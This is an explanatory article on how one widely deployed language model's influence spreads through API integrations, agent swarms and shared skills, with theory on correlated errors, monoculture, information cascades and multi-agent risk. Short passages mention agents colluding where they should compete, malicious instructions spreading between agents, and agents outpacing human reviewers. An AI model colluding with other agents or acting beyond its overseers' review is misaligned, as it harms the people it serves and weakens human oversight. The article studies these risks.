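# How AI agents and API integrations spread the influence of widely deployed models

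## How one model comes to act in many places

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces, piece by piece, what is likely to follow. Building a strong one takes so much money and computing power that few companies do it, and most other organisations pay to use theirs. A bank, a school and a furniture shop may each offer an assistant under its own name while the same model writes the answers for all of them. All three assistants then share the model's traits, such as a favourite phrase, a gap in its knowledge, a bias towards one brand or a tendency to take shortcuts. Increasingly, the model also acts, because developers connect it to tools that let it send mail, edit files, spend money or start further copies of itself, and the output of one copy can become the input of another.

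A model's provider is the company that makes and serves it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service. A model's reach is the number of people, products and decisions it affects. Following a single request shows how that number grows so large.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer uses a furniture shop's chat window to ask whether they can still return a lamp they bought six weeks ago. The question goes first to the shop's own server, where software puts together a much longer text. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the shop wrote once and that precedes every conversation (be polite, follow the returns policy below, never promise a refund above £200). The conversation so far, perhaps the customer's order record, and the new question follow. The software adds the name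 of a model and a few settings, then sends everything to the model's provider through its API (application programming interface), the channel by which one company's software can call on another's. The provider uses a secret string, the API key, to identify whom to bill. An API integration is an arrangement like this one, in which one company's product sends its requests to another company's model.

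At the provider, software checks the key, looks up which model the name stands for, and may apply the provider's own filters or instructions. It splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and feeds them to the model. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The provider then sends the answer back to the shop's server, and it appears in the chat window under the shop's logo, often with no sign of whose model wrote it.

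The weights do not change between requests, so the provider can load identical copies onto thousands of machines. The copy that handles the lamp question is interchangeable with the one that drafts a letter for a law firm a second later. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two copies may word an answer differently and will sometimes disagree outright, but they have the same probability of giving any particular answer to the same input. If a model misreads a certain kind of returns clause once in a thousand times, a million such questions a day will produce about a thousand wrong answers, spread across the shops that use the model, even though the shops have no contact with each other.

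The path can be longer than this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their own customers (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Some deployers go through a router, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter, whose figures appear below, offers more than 400 models through one interface, and its customers can switch between them without building a new integration (Forrester, *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, 2026).

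### From a request to an agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. The furniture shop could give its model tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and writing to the warehouse. Each request to the provider would then include a description of those tools. The model can respond with an answer or with a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. During the loop, the agent can issue a refund before anyone has read its output.

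A harness can also offer a tool that starts another agent. An agent with 500 supplier contracts to check might start twenty sub-agents and give them 25 contracts each. The sub-agents may well run on the same weights as the first agent, and they all follow instructions it wrote, so one badly worded sentence in those instructions can spoil all 500 checks. A group of many agents that work at the same time and share messages, files or a common goal is called an agent swarm.

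Agents use far more tokens than people in conversation do, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the harness must resend the earlier instructions, files and tool results at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, a task of *n* steps sends *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, the model processes about 10 million tokens, though only 200,000 are distinct. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of the company's own traffic, the average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from API keys it classes as human, and input made up 99% of agentic usage.

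### Where one change reaches everyone downstream

The deepest place to change a model is in its weights. When a provider trains a model further or replaces it, the new weights shape every answer in every product that uses them, whatever the deployer has written in its system prompt. A deployer that only rents a model can steer it with instructions but cannot see or edit its weights.

The provider also chooses default settings, which apply when a request leaves a value blank. These can determine how randomly the model picks tokens, how long it may reason before answering, which filters screen the text, and sometimes which of several models handles an easy question. Changing a default affects only the deployers who never set that value, but there can be many of them because leaving a setting alone takes no effort.

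A system prompt reaches the users of the product it belongs to, which for a furniture shop may be a few thousand people. A provider that runs its own chat product is also a deployer, and a single edit to that product's system prompt can affect far more people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a recap of its September developer conference, gives the number of users whom outside developers can reach inside ChatGPT as 1.2 billion. Companies that use the API write their own system prompts and do not inherit ChatGPT's.

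Agents have added further layers of shared instruction. The Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, reported OpenAI's announcement that three of its products run on one agent framework: the coding agent Codex, ChatGPT Work, and Dots, a personal agent that is always on. OpenAI also introduced versions of Dots for particular jobs, such as accounting or marketing, which a company configures centrally for its staff. Agents can load skills, which are reusable folders of instructions for a given kind of task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academics working with them, found that the share of weekly users whose agents invoked a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures cover the use of any skill, so the share who depend on the same one is smaller. Some skills come with the product,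 and users can share others within and between organisations. A faulty skill works much like a faulty system prompt, but affects only the tasks that call for it.

The model name in a request determines how suddenly a product switches to new weights. A fixed version, or snapshot, has a date or number in its name and always refers to the same weights, so a request to an imaginary "heron-2026-03-01" gets the same weights in November as in March. An alias such as "heron-latest" refers to whichever version the provider has currently assigned to it. When the provider assigns it a new version, every product that uses the alias starts to behave differently that day, even if its deployer has changed no code. Deployers on a fixed version can test the new one and switch when they are ready, at least until the provider retires the old version and gives them all the same deadline. A product on a fixed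 version can still change because of a new filter or default setting, even though its weights stay the same.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A deployer that runs its own copy of such an open-weight model is protected from changes made elsewhere, but it doesn't get the developer's fixes unless it downloads the new version.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford tried to show who is downstream of a given model by publishing a map of datasets, models and applications, with links marking which ones depend on others. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, which introduced the public map, Bommasani, Liao and Liang asked which products would suffer if the OpenAI API went down. They identified the ChatGPT API as one of four hubs, points with unusually many links, and noted that Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe already used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model,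 in their products.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) reported that by the following year the map held 568 entries, including 97 applications, from 117 organisations. The map has gaps because many companies advertised a product as using generative AI, or OpenAI's models, without saying which model. The researchers called these undisclosed links the "dark matter" of the supply chain and compared the situation with the car industry. When a batch of brakes proves defective, American regulators can trace the part across manufacturers and order a recall, and they have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. The researchers were not confident that anyone would even pass on word of a comparable fault in a model or dataset, let alone recall the products built on it.

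### How much work passes through these models

Nobody outside the providers can count the products built on a given model, so the available figures cover only parts of the market. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. A year later, Anthropic's filing for a share sale showed 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Neither figure shows how many products or people use the models, since a customer may be a lone programmer or a company with millions of users. It is also getting harder to separate a provider's product from other companies' products. 赛博禅心 describes a scheme that lets people sign in to the products of 16 partner companies with a ChatGPT account and use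 their ChatGPT allowance there.

OpenRouter produced the most detailed public count of agents, in a study of 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) dates the study to 8 December and adds that the payments company Stripe had bought OpenRouter the month before. Agentic keys sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. They accounted for 54% of spending but only 21% of requests.

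OpenRouter classifies each API key by its behavior, scoring it from 0 to 1 on a weighted combination of seven signals, including how often its requests call tools, the time between requests and the number of turns. Keys that score 0.5 or more are labeled agentic, those below 0.25 human, and the rest mixed. The average conversation in October ran to 112 turns on agentic keys and 6 on human ones. Four in five agentic requests involved a tool, but only about one in a hundred human requests did. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human ones. These differences partly reflect the definition, since tool use, turns and timing all count toward the score. OpenRouter cautions that a person may be closely supervising an agentic key.

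Tokens measure how much text models process, and the re-reading described above inflates that volume for agents. Requests are closer to a count of the times a model produced something, and by that measure agents were still a minority on the platform in November 2026, but a request from an agent is much more likely to end in an action. The fourfold rise in agents' share of tokens within a year is solid evidence of a shift in how people use models, but it does not mean that agents make four-fifths of the decisions.

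Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. They counted agents as running at once if they worked in separate threads and overlapped by at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of users on organisational accounts outside OpenAI and 63.9% of those on individual accounts never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. At the 99th percentile, these workers' agents ran for a total of about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only when several run at once.

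OpenAI's workforce is a poor guide to the ordinary office, as the researchers acknowledge, because its employees use the tools for free and all know them. It may still indicate where other workplaces are heading. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to move towards millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last weeks. The company warned prospective investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, and that the law leaves unclear when an agent's actions bind the organisation that deployed it. The Codex study measures only whether agents run at the same time, so it can't distinguish a swarm from five agents working on unrelated jobs with no shared files or messages.

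### Is use concentrating on a few models?

By the most visible measure, use has spread out. Open-weight models carried 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. They also passed half of all tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway for the first time in August 2026, reaching 56% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Even OpenRouter's most used model in the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, had only about 12% of tokens (652 billion of 5.4 trillion). Nearly two new models a day have since been added to OpenRouter.

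Closed models, whose providers keep the weights private, still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. EconoTimes reports that about 60% of organisations there use one model for most of their tasks and others for particular jobs. OpenRouter suggests that they may be buying cheap models for basic work and expensive ones for harder problems. If so, closed models' share of difficult or consequential decisions is larger than their share of tokens, but nobody has measured it.

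Open weights do not guarantee variety either. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same study, seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are in China, and their models account for 83% of open-weight tokens. Models with different names can also share a parent, because developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it a little further. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and programs. Nearly half of the applications named no model. The others named 2,975 models. The researchers followed the fine-tuning links from these models in both directions and arrived at a set of 109,211, of which 42.8% rely on other models. These links do not show how much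 of a parent model's behaviour survives fine-tuning.

OpenRouter may also be unrepresentative of the whole market. It sells easy switching between providers, so companies content with one provider have little reason to use it, and its traffic probably shows more variety than exists elsewhere. It was also small when the study began. OpenAI processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day, about eleven times what OpenRouter handled two months later. OpenRouter's weekly volume has since grown about 46-fold, so that ratio is out of date, but its figures still describe customers who chose a service that lets them switch. Monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, therefore seems to be a matter of degree and to vary by kind of work.

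### Three routes of influence

Suppose a thousand agents all recommend the same obscure supplier. This could have happened in three different ways.

The agents may simply share a model. Each one, working alone on its task, had the same odds of picking that supplier. This repetition follows directly from the request path. It does not require the agents to communicate or know about each other, or anyone to intend the result.

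Or the agents may have influenced each other. One may have recommended the supplier in a shared file, and a few others repeated the recommendation in their own text, until later agents found what looked like a settled preference. The first recommendation could have been an accident, so a rerun might end with a different supplier. Because the agents influence each other through text, this can also happen between agents built on different models, and it would stop if they could no longer read each other's text.

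Alternatively, a person with an interest in the supplier may have set up the thousand agents, given each a name and a personality, and told them all to praise the supplier in public. This campaigner chooses the aim and coordinates the agents, usually to influence a human audience. A false appearance of public agreement created by such accounts is called synthetic consensus.

The three routes can look identical to an observer who sees only the thousand recommendations. Giving the same agents the same task in isolation can separate the first two, because any agreement that remains is repetition. Detecting a campaign requires evidence about who controls the accounts and what instructions they gave. The routes can also combine. If a campaigner runs a thousand personas on one model, they will all share that model's habits, whether or not the campaigner wants them to, and personas that process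 each other's posts may drift from the campaigner's instructions.

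## What theory predicts about shared errors and cascades

A thousand agents that recommend the same supplier may provide no more evidence than three or four independent advisers. How much they provide depends on how often they make the same mistakes and whether later agents saw earlier recommendations. Statisticians and economists worked out the consequences of both long before language models existed, and most of their results apply to agents with some changes.

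### What a thousand opinions are worth

Suppose that *n* agents each estimate how many days a supplier will take to deliver. Each estimate misses the truth by some amount, and the variance σ², the average of the squared misses, measures how large these errors tend to be. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of only σ²/*n*. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), less cancels, and the variance of the average is

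σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A group of *m* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 agents and *r* = 0.3, this comes to 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3 independent agents. Ten agents with the same correlation are already equivalent to 2.7, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 3.33. Reducing the correlation has a much larger effect. At *r* = 0.01, the same thousand agents would be equivalent to 91.

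Copies of one model share the errors that come from their weights and instructions, such as an outdated picture of the supplier learned from the training data. The rest of each copy's error comes from the random choice of tokens and differs between copies. If nothing else varies, the correlation *r* is the shared fraction of the error variance. Averaging the answers from a hundred runs removes most of the random error but leaves the shared error intact. Giving the copies different documents to work from lowers *r*. Switching some of them to another company's model may lower it too, but the gain is limited because experiments have found that different models' errors are also correlated.

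The formula is about averages, but majority votes work in much the same way. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Eleven copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, if they always give the same answer, are still right only 70% of the time.

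Shared errors also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. A suitable applicant might apply to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always reaches the same verdict on the same application, the chance is one in five. With two models that err independently, each serving five employers, it is one in 25.

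Suitable applicants receive an average of two wrong rejections each in all three cases. With a single model, one-fifth of them receive all the wrong rejections, and the rest succeed everywhere. With independent employers, only 11% succeed everywhere, but almost everyone gets at least one offer.

### How firms can lose by adopting a better tool

Each employer in that example makes as many mistakes as before. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm when they compete for the same people.

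In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from the same vendor. All rankings contain errors. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same list, whereas the two staffs err independently. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

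A small case shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely to come from the staff and 2.15 times less likely to come from the algorithm. As a result, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. Averaged over both hiring orders, a firm's hire is worth:

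| | Rival relies on its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm relies on its staff** | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 6.17, but would have gotten 6.21 if neither had adopted it. Testing the algorithm against the staff would not reveal the problem, because the algorithm is more accurate.

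The loss arises when the second firm hires. If both firms use the same list, the second firm has to take the second name on it, and if the algorithm has underrated the best candidate, the error affects both firms. A firm with its own list would rank the remaining candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this happens whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list, so a fresh look is valuable. Second, a firm finds better people left when it hires after a less accurate rival.

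The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. Because an independent assessment is valuable, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its staff. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which this firm is indifferent between the two. Whichever it chooses at that level, it does worse than if both firms relied on staff, because a rival using staff is a weaker competitor. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both remain worse off than if it had never been on sale. The economists compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

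The effect is small in the worked examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in an example with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also constructed cases in which hiring goes from a net gain to a net loss, but these require candidates who cost more than they produce. The range of accuracy that produces a loss can also be narrow. In the small case above, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, both firms are better off sharing it.

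Some kinds of error produce no loss when firms share a ranking. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard way to generate imperfect rankings, an independent ranking has no added value, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking available. With 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can even do better by using its rival's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own. When Kleinberg and Raghavan let five firms choose in a fixed order, they found no simple rule for who should use the algorithm. The firm that hires first should always use the more accurate ranking, but every combination of choices by the other four was best at some pair of accuracy levels.

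More recent work also suggests that employers' losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. It is still unknown how large the loss can become in other models of monoculture. Total welfare also leaves out the applicant whom all ten employers reject, since in these models an employer who passes over one good candidate can hire another.

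Language models fit this theory imperfectly. Two firms that send the same applications to the same model, each with its own instructions, may get different rankings. Their errors would then be correlated but not identical, which should weaken the effect. A language model can also be cheap enough that firms adopt it even when it is less accurate than their staff, a case the theorem does not cover.

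### Failing the same people everywhere

The applicant's side of the problem needs a measure of its own. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measured it with a ratio:

*H* = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' individual failure rates

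The denominator of *H* is the share that would fail everywhere if failures were independent. For two employers who each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, that is 4%. *H* is 1 if they err independently and 5 if they use the same model, because both then reject the same 20%. For ten employers using one model with the same rejection rate, *H* is almost 2 million, so it makes sense to compare values only between groups with similar numbers of systems and similar failure rates.

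A ratio above 1 does not prove that the systems have anything in common. Some cases, such as a badly scanned application, are hard for every system and raise *H* even among systems built independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared groups of systems that differed in how much they shared.

The first experiment tested the effect of sharing training data. It used US census records to train separate small programs to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. It also used 1,000 German credit records. Either all the programs learned from the same people's records, or each learned from a different sample of the same source. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, but the programs trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, since few people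 were failed by every program and the counts are unstable.

In the census data, this pattern was visible for individuals but barely for racial groups, where *H* stayed close to 1. An audit that only compares average treatment across groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results. The researchers expected systems to fail the same people more often the more of a common model they kept. But among programs that spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, failures overlapped more for those trained from scratch than for those built on CLIP, a large image model. The researchers conjecture that the programs trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this. A shared model can therefore reduce shared failures if the alternative is for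 everyone to learn from the same narrow data.

Among the systems that did share a model, outcomes were most homogeneous when developers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top. Retraining all the weights made outcomes less homogeneous. However, the number of unchanged weights predicted homogenisation poorly. With the language model RoBERTa, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogenisation as full retraining.

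Renting a model through an API leaves its weights unchanged, which loosely resembles the more homogeneous method. The resemblance is loose because the models tested were small and predated ChatGPT, and the systems in each group performed different tasks, whereas the ten employers all make the same decision.

*When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a follow-up study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, based on 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded together more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom the other systems already handled correctly. The companies had not disclosed their training data or underlying models, so the researchers could not tell how much of the overlap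 came from shared components and how much from hard cases.

### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

Agents that can see each other's choices can also make the same mistakes even when their own information is independent. Two economics papers, written independently and published in 1992, explained how: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

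Suppose that agents choose one after another between suppliers A and B. One supplier is better, and A and B are equally likely to be it. Each agent runs an independent, private test that identifies the better supplier 70% of the time. It also sees the earlier agents' choices, but not their test results. It then picks the supplier that is more likely to be better, or tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

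Agent 1 has only its own test and follows it. Suppose it chooses A. Agent 2 also chooses A if its own test favours A. If its test favours B, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose Agent 2 also chooses A. Agent 3 then knows that Agent 1's test favoured A and that Agent 2's probably did. Even if Agent 3's own test favours B, there is still a 57% chance that A is right, so it chooses A regardless of its test.

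Agent 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from Agent 3's choice. It is in the same position as Agent 3 and also chooses A, as does every later agent. This is called an information cascade. Each agent does best by ignoring its own information, so the others never learn it. Agent 1,000 sees 999 agents in agreement, but only the first two choices carry any information, and the chance that A is better is still 75%.

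If Agents 1 and 2 choose differently, their choices cancel and Agent 3 starts afresh. With tests that are right with probability *p*, each pair of agents that starts afresh has three possible results:

- Both choose the better supplier, with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which is 59.5% for *p* = 0.7.
- Both choose the worse supplier, with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, or 19.5%.
- They choose differently, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or 21%, and the next pair starts afresh.

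After five pairs, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, about four in 10,000. The chance that the group eventually settles on the better supplier is 59.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or 75.3%. It settles on the worse one 24.7% of the time, however large it grows. A single agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so observing others reduces the error rate by only about five percentage points. If the agents could see each other's test results, a large group would almost certainly choose the better supplier.

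The outcome depends heavily on the order of the test results. If the first two favour A and the next two favour B, everyone chooses A, but if the same four results arrive in reverse order, everyone chooses B.

Cascades are also easy to break. The whole group is relying on about as much evidence as one or two tests provide, so one more published result favouring B is enough to make the next agent consult its own test again. Agents may also do so if they merely suspect that the better option has changed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which the better option has a 5% chance of changing after 100 agents have chosen, and the group's choice changes more than 9% of the time.

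Giving one agent better information can make the group less accurate. If Agent 1's test is slightly more accurate than the others and everyone knows it, Agent 2 defers to Agent 1 when their tests disagree, instead of tossing a coin. Every later agent defers too, so the group is only as reliable as Agent 1's single test. This is a plausible danger when one agent in a group runs on a model reputed to be stronger. When all tests are equally accurate, the group is right 84.5% of the time if agents follow their own test whenever the evidence is balanced, compared with 75.3% if they toss a coin.

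Cascades depend on choices that conceal what agents have found. An agent that could report any degree of confidence between 0 and 1 would usually reveal its test result, so the group would keep learning. Adding one cautious option helps less. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if agents can answer 0, ½ or 1 and large errors are penalised heavily enough, Agent 1 answers ½ whatever its test finds. Agent 2 learns nothing from that answer and does the same. In Banerjee's model, wrong cascades occur even with a continuous range of options, because only the exact right answer is rewarded. Finding the one faulty line in a long program is a similar task, since an agent gains nothing by looking near the line that others have named.

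### Where language models depart from the theory

Both 1992 models assume independent private information, which copies of a language model may not have. If all the agents run the same test and make the same errors, the group is wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than a cascade. Publishing the test results can prevent a cascade, but it can't correct an error that all the agents share. An agent that mistook 1,000 copies of one result for 1,000 independent results would be almost certain of its answer, but would still be right only 70% of the time.

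The theory also assumes that agents reason correctly about what they see. They know who chose first and who could see whom, and they realise that a long run of agreement may be based on only two choices. A language model may instead treat 999 matching recommendations as overwhelming evidence, which would make the cascade harder to break than the theory predicts. Or it may give its own result too much weight, which would help the group. Experiments have begun to measure how strongly language models herd.

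Unlike the agents in the theory, language models can explain their choices at length. An agent that reports "my test favoured B, but I chose A because the others did" gives later agents the information that a cascade normally hides. This helps only if the explanation is accurate, the harness passes it on along with the vote, and later agents use it.

### When a behaviour spreads and when it dies out

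In a cascade, agents compare options and consider what the whole group has chosen. A false claim, a bad habit or a malicious instruction can also pass from one agent to another through a single message. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for this kind of spread. For agents it is

*R* = number of agents that one affected agent reaches × chance that each of them adopts the behaviour

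Suppose an agent writes a faulty shortcut into its messages, and 20 other agents read them. If each reader has a 10% chance of adopting the shortcut and passing it on, each agent spreads it to two others on average, so *R* is 2. The expected number of new adopters doubles each round and reaches about 1,000 in the tenth. If the chance of adoption is 4%, *R* is 0.8. Each round is then smaller than the last on average, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first. A modest change in how readily agents copy each other can therefore determine whether an error stays local or spreads through the whole population.

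These figures are averages, so even with an *R* of 2, all 20 readers may happen to ignore the shortcut, or its first few adopters may fail to pass it on. If each reader decides independently, the chance that it dies out is about 18%. Growth also slows once many readers have adopted it. The average number of contacts can also be misleading, because an agent that writes to a file read by 5,000 others has far more influence than one that sends private messages.

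Monoculture affects *R* through the chance that each reader adopts the shortcut. If half of the 20 readers run on a different model that never adopts it, *R* falls from 2 to 1, and the spread no longer grows. If all 20 are copies of one model, they share the same weakness or resistance. A uniform population is therefore not always more vulnerable, but it is less likely to include some readers that stop the spread and lower the average chance of adoption.

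### A wider map of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is a much broader classification with three types of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

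Hammond and colleagues then list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Two, network effects and destabilising dynamics, are most directly relevant to how one model's influence spreads. The other five are unequal access to information, selection pressures in training and use, difficulty making commitments and building trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and weak security.

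Network effects, such as the gradual corruption of information, arise from the way agents are connected. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and researchers tested after each rewrite how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The proportion fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce this drop. Newer models probably lose less, but small losses still compound. At 1% per rewrite, about 40% of the facts would be gone after 50 rewrites.

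The connections between agents can also change. A developer's update may accidentally connect or disconnect large numbers of agents, and agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents rather than people. Hammond and colleagues also classify homogeneity under network effects, because a model that many agents depend on is an unusually important point in the network. Even models from different companies may share some biases and security flaws, because their training data overlap and may include text from other models.

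Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adjusting to each other. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. If, for example, one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less, the price rises by a factor of 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287 each round, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. Like the reproduction number, this factor produces growth when it is above 1 and decline when it is below 1.

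When the same feedback runs at high speed, it can leave people no time to intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. They suggest that such episodes could become more severe if a few models made the decisions for many seemingly different agents, which might then all try to sell at once.

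Adaptive systems can also cycle through the same behaviors, become chaotic, or change abruptly after a small adjustment. The evidence comes mostly from mathematical games and simple learning programs. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic dynamics among the most advanced AI systems when they wrote.

The classification's implications for safety work again include correlated failure. Developers usually test a model by itself and may accept a fault that is rare and minor. That judgment can be wrong if thousands of agents have the fault at the same moment, or if one agent's mistake becomes another's input. The classification identifies these mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

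### When sharing a model helps

Sharing a model has advantages beyond accuracy. It can help agents coordinate on tasks where they must do the same thing but it matters little what that thing is. Hammond and colleagues gave pairs of GPT-3.5 models traffic scenes in which they had to let an emergency vehicle through. When both used the original model, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, which they describe as the Indian convention, the pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows how much agents can gain from a shared convention when they have no time to negotiate one, but not how often different companies' models would clash, because the researchers gave the models conflicting rules on purpose.

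Models with a common origin may also be better at predicting each other. This is useful when two delivery robots meet in a corridor, but harmful when two sellers are supposed to compete.

If a task requires agents to do different things, identical agents are at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 copies of a model each independently pick one of 20 contracts to check at random. On average, about 36% of the contracts go unchecked, while others are checked more than once. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues proved a related result for agents that learn. In games where the players do best by choosing different actions, agents that start out identical and learn in the same way stay identical, and do worse than they could by taking different roles. Differences between the agents prevent this only if they exceed a certain threshold. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments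 that included language models playing Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players both lose heavily if neither gives way. An agent that starts 20 sub-agents can avoid this problem by assigning each of them its own contracts.

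## Experiments on which agents set a group's choices

Theory does not establish how readily language models follow each other or which ones they follow. Researchers have mostly tested this with choices that have no right answer, because an agent then has little to base its choice on except what other agents have done.

### The naming game

In the naming game, players meet in pairs and try to give the same name to the same thing. No player sees the whole group. The game tests whether the group still arrives at a convention, an arbitrary choice that everyone comes to share.

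In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, each group using one of four models. A program drew two agents at random and showed both the same ten letters in shuffled order. Each agent picked a letter without seeing the other's pick. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but did not mention a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

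Groups built on each of the four models settled on a single letter. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. The agents' behaviour in a two-letter version of the game shows why groups reach agreement. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99% of matches and switched after 97% of mismatches. When one letter gets slightly ahead, the agents using it match more often, so more of them keep it and more of the others switch to it.

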